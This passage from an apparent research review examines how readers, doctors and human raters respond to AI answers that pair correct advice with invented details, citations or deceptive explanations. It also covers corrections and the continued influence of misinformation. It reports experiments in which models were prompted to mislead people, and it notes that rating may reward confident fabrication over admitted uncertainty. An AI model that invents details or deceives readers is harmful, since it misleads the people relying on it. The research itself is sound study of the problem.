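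### The missing experiment

To test whether a correct gist makes invented details more believable, researchers would have to vary the accuracy of the gist and the detail independently, and ask readers about each detail separately. For a question about antibiotics and colds, they could write six short answers about a real trial, pairing correct advice, incorrect advice or no advice with either the trial's real date or an invented one.

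The invented date should be as plausible as the real one. Participants would need to be able to tell whether the advice was right, because readers can't trust an answer more for its correct gist unless they know the gist is correct. Answers without any advice would provide the neutral comparison missing from the experiments on half-truths.

The four routes predict different results.

| Route | Effect of a correct gist on belief in a detail | Invented details compared with real ones |
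|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | Belief rises, even for details that nobody could check | Belief rises for both |
| Oversight | Little effect, unless a fitting gist helps to hide the error | Readers seldom mark them while reading, but reject them when asked directly |
| Ignorance | No effect | Equally believable |
| Tolerance | No effect | Less believable, but the whole answer still gets a good rating |

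Asking participants about a detail draws their attention to it, so they could notice errors they would otherwise miss, and those misses are what researchers want to measure. Participants should therefore first read each answer and mark anything they doubt, and only then judge the details one by one. They should also rate the answer as a whole, which would show whether they accept it despite doubting some of its details.

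Participants should be able to check some of the details from memory, and others only by looking them up. If a correct gist made people more likely to accept the details they would have to look up, the reason couldn't be that they overlooked errors they knew enough to catch.

It can be reasonable to trust an answer's details more when its gist is correct, because getting a hard question right is some evidence that the details are right too. The experiment should therefore include both easy and hard questions. If a correct gist raised belief in the details just as much for easy questions, people would be giving the model too much credit for common knowledge. The researchers would also have to measure how often the model's details are right for each kind of question.

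Such an experiment would be affordable. If carry-over were as large as the effect of implication that Mikell and Powell found, a rise in acceptance from about 50% to 57%, an 80% chance of detecting it between two versions of an answer would require roughly this many judgements of each version:

> 7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.57 × 0.43) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 790

The multiplier 7.84 is standard for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. Six versions would need about 4,700 judgements, and more in practice, because judgements by the same person tend to resemble each other. But Nahar and colleagues collected over 7,500 ratings in their first study and paid participants $3.60 each, or about $1,500 in total.

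### Invented reasons for a wrong verdict

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, came fairly close to this design. Their 589 participants rated headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then saw an AI verdict on each headline and could revise their rating. Some participants also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. The verdict was sometimes wrong.

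A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. If the verdict is the gist and the explanation provides the details, then false details lent credibility to a wrong gist, rather than the gist lending credibility to the details.

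The effect depended partly on whether the explanation logically supported the verdict. When it didn't, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than when it did, a difference about as large as the increase explanations had produced. This agrees with the evidence that people believe claims more when they fit together. Trust in AI seems to have mattered less. People who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by a wrong verdict given without an explanation, but the explanations had no clear extra effect on them. This suggests that the explanations persuaded people through their content, not by making the system seem more trustworthy.

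Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. People who already lean towards the right answer have much less room to change their rating when an honest explanation agrees with them than when a deceptive one disagrees, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more persuasive than truth. The comparison with bare wrong verdicts is better evidence of the explanations' effect, because the verdict was the same and only the explanation differed.

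Feeling knowledgeable did not protect people either. Those who considered themselves better informed about a false headline's topic believed the headline more after a deceptive explanation. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a persuasive explanation may have made them feel better informed.

The study by Danry and colleagues can't measure whether a right verdict makes invented reasons more believable, because it never paired the two. Danry and colleagues paired right verdicts with honest explanations and wrong verdicts with deceptive ones, and discarded explanations whose truth did not match the headline's. They also asked participants whether they believed the headline, but not whether they believed the reasons. Pairing each kind of verdict with both kinds of explanation, and asking about the reasons, would provide most of the experiment needed to measure this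 effect.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people were also more confident in a model's answers when the explanations were longer, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This mainly concerns readers who don't know enough to judge an answer directly and have to rely on signs such as length. The invented trial makes the reply about colds longer, so it could increase confidence in the whole reply even among people who skip over the figures.

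References may do the same. Ryser and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people tended to trust AI answers with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones. Trust typically fell when people checked the references and found them inaccurate.

### Doctors, programmers and memory

Some people who read AI text have to take responsibility for it, such as doctors whose health systems use AI to draft their replies to patients' messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of a portal with this feature, in which researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at a large rural health system.

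In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 simulated messages, and four of the AI drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the AI drafts were trustworthy.

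Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. If those percentages are for individual drafts, no more than nine doctors sent any one draft unedited. At least four doctors therefore paid enough attention to each flawed draft to change something, but left the error in or only partly fixed it.

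Oversight is the most likely explanation, because doctors know a great deal about medicine. But neither summary shows whether the doctors could have recognised each error if asked about it directly. Some may have noticed a problem but thought it too small to fix, which would be tolerance. The flawed drafts also included harmful omissions, which differ from invented details because they leave no wrong words to notice.

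Trust could have carried over from one draft to the next. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, and a doctor who found the early ones reliable might have checked the later ones less carefully. That effect is different from a correct gist lending credibility to a detail in the same draft. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to plant the same error in a draft with sound advice and in one with bad advice.

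Programmers had similar trouble with early ChatGPT answers. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. In a small user study, programmers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones in 35% of cases, partly because the answers were thorough and well written. Current models write far better code, so the error rate is only of historical interest. The programmers could have missed errors through inattention or lack of knowledge, and they may have tolerated some errors in answers that were well written. The overall figures don't separate errors in the main point from errors in details, so they are not evidence that a correct gist makes false details more believable.

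Small falsehoods can also affect what people remember. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, gave 180 people an article to read. Some then read an honest or misleading summary, some discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes the design in more detail. The articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain, and the misleading chatbot mixed false claims with facts from the article. Participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article. Five of the questions were about the false claims.

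People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. They were also less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups. The misleading summary had a weaker effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say it increased false memories, while Hedrih reports the increase was too small to rule out chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

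This seems close to the case of a correct gist with invented details, since most of what the chatbot told people could have been true. Participants had also read the real article shortly before, so they had a chance to learn what it contained. Their mistakes are therefore mainly evidence about how people fail to notice errors, much like the errors people pick up from stories. But the questions were about what the article contained, not what was true. Someone could remember the false point from the conversation, forget its source and attribute it to the article, whether or not they had ever thought about its accuracy.

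The experiment also didn't include a chatbot that gave people the same false points without the true ones, so it can't show that the surrounding truth made the falsehoods more memorable. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory is less relevant because its misleading information was in the questions, as in the Moses illusion. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) simulated interviews with crime witnesses and used suggestive questions to induce false memories in 200 participants.

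Everyday users report a different way of catching hallucinations. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, in the winter of 2024 to 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. Of those who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content.

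An invented detail in an otherwise good answer comes with no such sign. If readers use an answer's general quality to decide when to be suspicious, a correct gist could keep them from checking the details, even if it didn't make those details more believable. The survey can't show how often this happens, because people can only report the hallucinations they noticed. One participant had not noticed any but couldn't "rule out being affected".

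## What do people still believe after a detail has been corrected?

Readers who miss an invented detail may later learn that it was false, perhaps when a colleague looks up the reference or the chatbot corrects the error. But false information can keep affecting people's reasoning even when they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

### The warehouse fire

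Many experiments on this effect use a story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave students a booklet of short messages about the investigation, which ran roughly as follows:

1. A fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet started the fire.
2. A police investigator has reports that the closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders.
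3. Firefighters describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes.
4. The investigator sends a second message, which states that the closet was actually empty.

The students wrote down what they remembered, did something else for ten minutes, and then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Johnson and Seifert counted the answers that relied on the paint and gas. In their second experiment, 81 students each read one of four versions.

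| What the students read | Answers that relied on paint and gas | Answers that relied on arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a message that the closet was empty | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| The same correction, plus evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Evidence of arson, with no mention of paint and gas | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The correction alone made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who read it could recall it. The correction worked much better when the next message reported petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums.

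According to Johnson and Seifert, people still rely on the paint and gas after a bare correction because they have no other explanation for the smoke and explosions. A correction that names arson as the cause gives them one.

Their first experiment, with 61 students, suggests that remembering the paint and gas isn't enough to produce the effect. One group read that the closet was empty but that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Although 80% of them remembered what the shop sold, they averaged 1.13 answers that relied on paint and gas. Students who read that paint and gas were in the closet averaged 3.88, or 3.40 if they also read the correction.

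Later experiments have found weaker effects. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the study with 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. People who read the false report and its correction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers involving paint and gas. People who read from the start that the closet was empty gave those answers 15.8, about what an even split would produce. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.52 in a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert. With so few participants, the true value could be from 0.08 to 1.29.

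The advantage of a replacement cause is also less certain than it appeared in the original experiment. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) reports an online version with 78 people. Both kinds of correction reduced references to the paint and gas, but the results were inconclusive about whether adding the arson explanation helped.

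*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, misinformation still had a small effect after it was corrected, a correlation of 0.05. Coherent corrections worked better, which fits the idea that people need an explanation to replace the one they lose.

Researchers disagree about whether corrections of scientific claims work at all. Chan and Albarracin found that attempts to debunk such claims fail on average, and they defend that finding against criticism from Butler and colleagues in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Experiments that compare corrected myths with uncorrected ones give reason to side with the critics, at least when the correction explains why the myth is wrong.

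### Does the form of a correction matter?

Advice on corrections often concerns whether to state the myth or the fact first. Stating the myth first lets readers notice that the fact contradicts it, while stating the fact first makes it more prominent. A correction can also leave the myth out, since repeating it may make it more familiar and so more believable.

Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, compared these formats in four experiments. The first two, with 588 Americans and 1,002 students on an online course, corrected myths about climate change. Order made no difference to overall beliefs in either experiment. But in the first, where the correction said that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans cause global warming, people who read the myth first estimated the share at 77% instead of 89%.

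The other two experiments used corrections of about 65 words for myths such as "alcohol promotes sleep" and left other myths uncorrected. In the third experiment, 99 people rated their beliefs immediately. In the fourth, 197 students rated theirs one or three weeks later. Every format reduced belief in the myths, even after three weeks. In the fourth experiment, the largest difference between formats accounted for about 2% of the variation in belief, after setting aside other sources of variation. When Swire-Thompson and colleagues included the uncorrected myths in the comparison, the figure was 28%. Correcting a myth mattered far more than the format of the correction, although after a delay, stating the myth first worked slightly better than stating the fact first.

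A correction could still do harm by introducing a myth to people who had never heard it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested this with 1,718 people and claims chosen to be unfamiliar, such as the true claim that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Some participants saw only a fact-check, which repeated the claim and marked it true or false without giving reasons. Later they answered questions that depended indirectly on the claim, then rated their belief in the claim itself, both from 0 to 10.

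In the first experiment, people who had seen false claims only in corrections reasoned slightly more in line with those claims a week later than people who had seen neither (5.40 versus 5.06). There was no such difference in the second experiment (4.99 versus 5.01), and in the third, people who had seen the corrections reasoned less in line with the claims (4.74 versus 5.11). So there is little reason to fear that naming an invented trial to withdraw it will make people believe in it.

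The second experiment, with 939 people, also showed how quickly a bare label loses its effect. These are the differences from people who had seen neither the claims nor the fact-checks:

| Fact-check | Measure | Straight away | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked false | Reasoning | −1.36 | −0.02 |
| Marked false | Belief | −1.92 | −0.30 |
| Marked true | Reasoning | +2.10 | +0.71 |
| Marked true | Belief | +1.79 | +1.94 |

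After a week, the effect of "false" had almost gone, while "true" still raised belief as much as before. Ecker and colleagues' explanation is that people who forget the label but recognise the claim lean towards believing it because it is familiar, whether it was true or false. However, the third experiment did find some effect of "false" after a week.

A popular compromise is the "truth sandwich", which *Debunking nutrition myths* (2023) describes as correct information before and after a passage that states and refutes the myth. Two handbooks for people who write about climate change and vaccination recommend it. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (2025) reports two experiments on cancer myths with 1,046 people. In *Supplementary Materials for Truth Sandwich*, the sandwich and the ordinary correction use the same three paragraphs to address the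 myth that sharks don't get cancer. The sandwich opens with a paper showing that they do, and the ordinary correction opens with the myth.

Both formats were highly effective, and the sandwich worked no better than the other format immediately or after two weeks. Among the participants most sympathetic to alternative medicine, both corrections still lowered belief after two weeks, but neither clearly changed answers to questions that depended indirectly on the myth. This resembles the result of the warehouse fire study, where people could recall a correction and still reason as if they hadn't read it.

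The truth sandwich may have other benefits. *Beyond Belief Correction* (2024) found that people who read corrections in this format thought better of the fact-checkers' intentions and were the least resistant to reading more fact-checks.

### Withdrawing only a detail

In the warehouse story, the false report is the main explanation of the fire. The main claim in the reply about colds is true, so a correction would withdraw only the trial by Harlow and Dente. None of these experiments tested that kind of correction, but they give some idea of what would happen to different kinds of detail.

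The figure of 1,846 adults doesn't explain anything else in the answer, so it is most like the paint and gas in the shop across the street, which students remembered but seldom drew conclusions from. A reader might likewise recall the number after a correction but infer nothing from it. The comparison is imperfect because nobody told the students that the shop didn't sell paint.

People are more likely to keep believing the trial's finding because it follows from the advice. Someone who learns that Harlow and Dente never ran a trial would still expect any such trial to find no benefit. A few weeks later, they may remember that "a study showed it" and forget that the study was invented. This does little harm to a person with a cold, since the advice is right, but it matters if they repeat the reference to someone else.

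Details that people act on are a more serious problem. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to leave two hours between rilpivirine and an antacid, then withdraws the figure without giving another. The patient still has to choose a number, and two is the only one they have read. The correction should give the right interval, four hours, because the patient needs a number to follow. If people respond to corrected numbers as they do to corrected causes, giving the right interval would also reduce their reliance on the wrong one, as the arson message did by supplying another cause.

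A correction might tell the reader that the advice is right but the source is invented. Ecker and colleagues' results suggest that the reader will remember the first point longer than the second. The reader could end up remembering that somebody checked the answer and approved it.

Withdrawing a detail may instead make people doubt a true gist. Psychologists have found a "tainted truth effect", in which a mistaken warning makes people discard accurate information. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found something similar with accurate corrections. In their fourth experiment, people who saw only corrected myths about a topic later rated true statements about it as less true than people who had seen nothing about it did, possibly because they had concluded that most claims about the topic were false. The third experiment didn't find this effect, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues caution that it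 could be a product of the test, which put the myths and the related facts side by side.

It can be reasonable to believe the gist less after a detail is corrected. A reader who accepted that antibiotics don't cure colds only because of the fabricated trial should go back to doubting it until they find a better reason, while a reader who already knew it has no new reason to doubt it. An experiment on whether corrections weaken belief in the gist would therefore have to measure what people believed before they read the answer.

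People with firm views may keep them even after a detail is corrected. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), tested fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims during the 2016 US presidential campaign. One fact-check answered his speech about an "epidemic" of violent crime with FBI data showing that violent crime had fallen over the long term. The fact-checks made people's factual beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on their attitudes towards Trump.

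These people gave up a detail and kept the gist, if the gist is a reader's overall view. That may be rational, because people support or oppose a candidate for many reasons, and one wrong claim about crime may not have been among them. But keeping the view doesn't show that it was right. People usually have much less invested in a chatbot's answer, so they may be quicker to abandon its gist, especially if they had no opinion on the subject before they asked.

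### Flagging some claims and not others

A correction can also change belief in claims it doesn't mention. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues reported an "implied truth effect", which Swire-Thompson and colleagues summarise as follows: flagging some false claims can increase belief in false claims that aren't flagged. Readers seem to take the missing flag as a sign that someone checked the claim and found nothing wrong. When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect slightly reversed.

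If a checker flags only some of the claims in an AI answer, readers could assume the others have been confirmed. For example, if it flags the number of adults in the Harlow and Dente trial but not the date, a reader may trust the date, although the AI made up both.

How far a missing flag should reassure the reader depends on the checker. Suppose that 5% of a model's details are wrong, and that a checker flags 60% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. In a thousand details:

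| | Wrong | Right | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | About 48 | 39% |
| Not flagged | 20 | About 902 | 2% |

A detail without a flag is somewhat more likely to be correct here, since the chance of an error falls from 5% to 2%. But that applies only to details the checker examined. If it skipped the date because it couldn't find the trial, the missing flag is no evidence that the date is correct, and the reader can't tell that the date was skipped unless the display also marks unchecked claims.

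Most of the flagged details are right, so a reader who rejected every flagged claim would discard more true details than false ones. The tainted truth effect would do the most damage here. With only a red mark, readers have to rely on a checker whose flags are wrong more often than right, but a link to the evidence would let them judge the claim themselves.

Warning people before they read, instead of correcting them afterwards, can reduce the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe statements more when they are repeated. *Only half of what i'll tell you is true* (Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz, 2020) reports three experiments in which the effect was more than twice as large when participants were not warned beforehand that some statements would be false. The difference remained three to six days later.

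Jalbert and colleagues note that experiments on repetition commonly include such a warning, so they probably underestimate how much repetition affects people who don't expect falsehoods. Someone who trusts a chatbot may be closer to the unwarned participants. Repetition makes both true and false statements more believable, so a warning that weakens this effect doesn't necessarily help people tell them apart. The label that Nahar and colleagues put on AI answers did seem to help people do so.

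### When institutions keep their conclusions

An institution that publishes invented references has to decide whether its findings still hold without them, much as the reader of a corrected answer has to decide whether to believe the rest. Deloitte said its Australian report was just as sound without the invented material, which could be true, even if it sounds self-serving. If the consultants reached their findings by examining the welfare system itself and added academic references afterwards for support, removing the references doesn't change the evidence for those findings.

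The argument fails when a conclusion depended on the withdrawn material. A quotation from a judgment is normally evidence of what the law requires, so any recommendation that relied on the invented quotation in Deloitte's report would need support from a real judgment or have to be removed. Deloitte's assurance can't settle whether its recommendations depended on invented material, because a firm in its position would want to give the same assurance either way. A convincing defence would list what each invented reference supported and what evidence remains without it.

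The legal claim against Haringey shows why this has to happen point by point. The argument about the man's medical evidence could stand without the fake case it cited, but removing the fake cases would not have corrected the statute misstated elsewhere in the claim. The solicitors' phrase "cosmetic errors" was partly defensible for the medical argument but wrong for the misstated law.

Invented references are also evidence about how carefully someone worked, even if no conclusion depended on them. Suppose that nine in ten reports come from careful teams, whose findings are right 95% of the time, and the rest from careless teams, whose findings are right 60% of the time. A reader should then give an unchecked finding a probability of about 0.92. Suppose also that 1% of careful teams' reports contain an invented reference, compared with 30% of careless teams' reports. When one turns up:

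> Chance of an invented reference: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039
>
> Chance that the team was careful: 0.009 ÷ 0.039 = 0.23
>
> Chance that an unchecked finding is right: 0.23 × 0.95 + 0.77 × 0.60 = 0.68

The figures are made up, but they show how a reference that supported nothing can still be a good reason to doubt the rest of a report. That doubt remains after the reference is deleted, until someone checks the findings. The advice about colds is much easier to check, because any health service can confirm it, while few outsiders can reproduce the findings of a long consultants' report.

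## Do human raters mark answers down for invented details?

People who rate answers for AI developers have to give a verdict within minutes, often on a subject they don't know well, so they can't wait for someone else to check the claims.

### What a rater's job involves

The simplest rating task is the preference comparison. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) hired 377 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each saw a question with two answers side by side and chose one or declared a tie. To discourage careless clicking, the page didn't accept a choice for the first 20 seconds. Two 100-word answers take 50 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, so the delay didn't guarantee that people read both. Wu and Aji also recruited 20 "experts", who held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country and spent about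 two minutes on each pair.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had separate groups of crowdworkers evaluate AI answers. One group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked each answer for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, refusing a reasonable request and getting facts wrong.

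In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) trained their raters and gave them sources. Candidates read guidelines, judged five trial answers and received personal feedback. The 34 people who did the main task first rated how fluent and how helpful an answer was, then judged whether the pages it cited supported each sentence. They took about four minutes to rate an answer with citations.

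For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from members of the public, who asked their own questions on a website and chose between replies from two unnamed chatbots. These visitors knew best what they wanted, but many presumably asked because they didn't know the answer. Three experts who judged 100 of the pairs of replies agreed with the visitor's vote 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

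### Answers with invented names and numbers

Wu and Aji's experiment comes closest to the reply about colds. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and edited the answers that hadn't come out as planned. In the versions with minor errors, most of the errors were invented names or wrong numbers. One answer about coping with stress sensibly recommended meditation but added "guided by a professional like John Zen". Major errors changed the advice itself, for example to drinking ten cups of coffee a day. Other versions were correct but short or badly written.

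Wu and Aji turned the raters' choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player gains points by winning and loses them by losing. If versions A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the share of points that A should win against B, counting a tie as half a win, is

> E_A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
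| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct facts, grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

The crowd rated the correct answer only 17 rating points above the one with a single minor error, so the correct answer should win about 52% of the points when the two are compared. That share is 54% with the experts and 60% with GPT-4. Being short lowered an answer's rating far more than a minor error did. The longer answer with a minor error should win 65% of the points against the short correct one when either the crowd or the experts judge, and 86% when GPT-4 does.

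The experts marked answers down when the errors were numerous or serious. Based on their judgments, the correct answer would be expected to win 69% of the points against an answer with several minor errors and 83% against one with several major errors. The crowd's figures were 58% and 59%, so the crowd hardly distinguished invented names from harmful advice. The experts judged only 200 pairs, and some versions appeared in as few as 28 of them, so the size of their penalty for one minor error is very uncertain.

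These ratings don't show whether people missed the errors or tolerated them, so Wu and Aji repeated the exercise with separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, the experts' ratings gave the correct answer 63% of the points against an answer with one minor error, up from 54% in the overall ratings. The experts may have noticed some errors and tolerated them, though a difference of that size could be chance. The crowd's figure rose only from 52% to 54%. The crowd also rated short answers full of major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones, at 955 and 963, so they seem to have mostly missed the errors.

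GPT-4's tolerance of errors was easier to see because it gave reasons. It sometimes pointed out several major errors in an answer and still preferred it to a short correct one. GPT-4 is long out of date as a judge, and later evidence suggests that models don't always favour length. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) compared long and normal passages that all contained true answers. Models favoured the long passage between 40% and 55.5% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions, which was not a significant preference. But the models were using the passages to answer questions, so a model that grades answers might still favour the longer one.

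### Confident wording and overall impressions

Hosking and colleagues compared the overall scores from one group of raters with the errors that a second group marked. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The first group may have cared little about facts, or they may not have noticed the errors that the second group marked.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively or cautiously. They then checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate how many contained errors. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. The crowdworkers also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer in the cautious ones. The researchers knew what they were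 testing, so their count isn't perfectly neutral.

A sentence about a trial of 1,846 adults probably sounds more assertive than "studies generally find no benefit". If so, the invented trial could make raters less likely to suspect the rest of the answer. But the experiment varied the tone of answers, not how specific they were.

Hosking and colleagues also found that raters' overall impression of an answer affects how they judge its parts. To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers paired some answers with the wrong question. This doesn't change whether an answer's facts are true, and they had told raters to judge facts regardless of the question. The raters still marked more factual errors in the mismatched answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters decided an answer was bad and then assumed it contained mistakes.

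This is the closest these studies of raters come to showing carry-over. It resembles the result of the half-truth experiments, where a false opening seemed to lower belief more than a true one raised it. Some raters may also have taken "incorrect" to mean wrong for the question asked.

### Citations that don't support the answer

Liu and colleagues tested four early AI search engines in the spring of 2023.

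| Search engine | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences fully supported | Perceived usefulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

Raters found YouChat the most useful of the four systems, although its citations were the least accurate and supported only about one sentence in nine. Usefulness and citation accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 across the systems, but this isn't conclusive because it rests on four points and the usefulness scores differ by less than 0.3.

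The raters also scored usefulness before they judged the citations, so a bad citation was unlikely to lower the score. Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that Bing Chat often copied from the pages it cited even when they were irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. Those statements were well cited but didn't answer the question, so raters were right to find them less useful.

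Search Arena provides newer evidence from many more people. Miroyan and colleagues found that longer answers and answers with more citations were more likely to win a vote. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it.

| Type of citation | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
| Contradicts the claim | No significant effect |

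The coefficients are on a normalised scale. An answer one unit ahead in either supporting or irrelevant citations would win about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal answer. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between the two kinds. The irrelevant group included invented connections and claims that subtly departed from the source, which are close to fabricated details.

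However, the analysis is correlational. An answer with more irrelevant citations probably makes more claims, and users may have liked the claims and ignored the citations. The result for contradicting citations is also hard to interpret, because there may have been too few to measure, or users may have noticed some of the contradictions and marked those answers down enough to cancel the usual benefit of citations. An experiment that kept the text the same and changed only the citations could separate these possibilities.

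### Why specifics please raters

Raters often have good reason to like specifics. Miroyan and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, on a general chat site. They hid the citations so these couldn't influence the vote. People who wanted to look up a fact preferred the version with search. The researchers attribute this preference to that version's precise figures, dates and names. Most of those specifics were presumably real.

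But psychologists have found that specifics can also make a statement more convincing when they shouldn't. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested people's grasp of a basic rule of probability:

> P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

In the standard demonstration of the conjunction fallacy, participants read about Linda, who had majored in philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They ranked eight statements by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" (reproduced in Rapaport, 2007, *Introduction to Cognitive Science*). Between 80% and 90% of people ranked the longer statement as more probable, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

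People may have read the shorter statement as implying that Linda wasn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version in which each person saw only one of the two statements. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins reports that among their 86 participants, the longer statement had an average rank of 3.3 and the shorter one 4.4, where 1 is most probable. A replication with 1,032 people by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues found no support for ambiguous wording as the cause of the effect. But it found no effect for a second character, James, so the fallacy may depend on the description.

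The invented trial fits people's idea of sound medical advice, much as being a feminist fits the description of Linda. A rater who commits the conjunction fallacy would think the reply more likely to be true with the trial than without it. A rater who believes the trial took place has good reason to be more confident in the advice, but not in the whole reply.

Here the detail makes the whole answer more credible, which is the reverse of carry-over. The two effects could reinforce each other if correct advice makes a rater believe the trial is real and the trial then makes the rater think more highly of the answer.

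Details can also make their source seem more reliable. In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes an experiment that Bell and Loftus published in 1989. Students read about a trial in which a prosecution eyewitness identified the defendant and a defence eyewitness said the culprit was someone else. In some versions, the defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items"; in others, "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". When the prosecution witness admitted that she couldn't remember the items, 47% of students voted to convict after the vague testimony, but only 6% after the detailed testimony. When nobody asked her about the items, the detail had no significant effect.

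The students judged that the detailed witness had a better memory for the culprit's face. That inference is unsafe, because in a 1981 study that Bell cites, people who identified a culprit correctly were worse at remembering peripheral details. The effect is also unreliable, as four later studies found that minor details did not significantly change how honest people seemed.

A rater who compares two replies about colds, one that cites a trial and one that doesn't, is in much the same position as the students who never heard the second witness questioned. The comparison might come out differently if the second reply said it couldn't name a particular trial. It would then resemble the witness who admitted she couldn't remember, and raters might prefer the reply with the invented trial. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would mean that raters mark a model down more for admitting a gap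 than for not mentioning it.

### Precise but wrong

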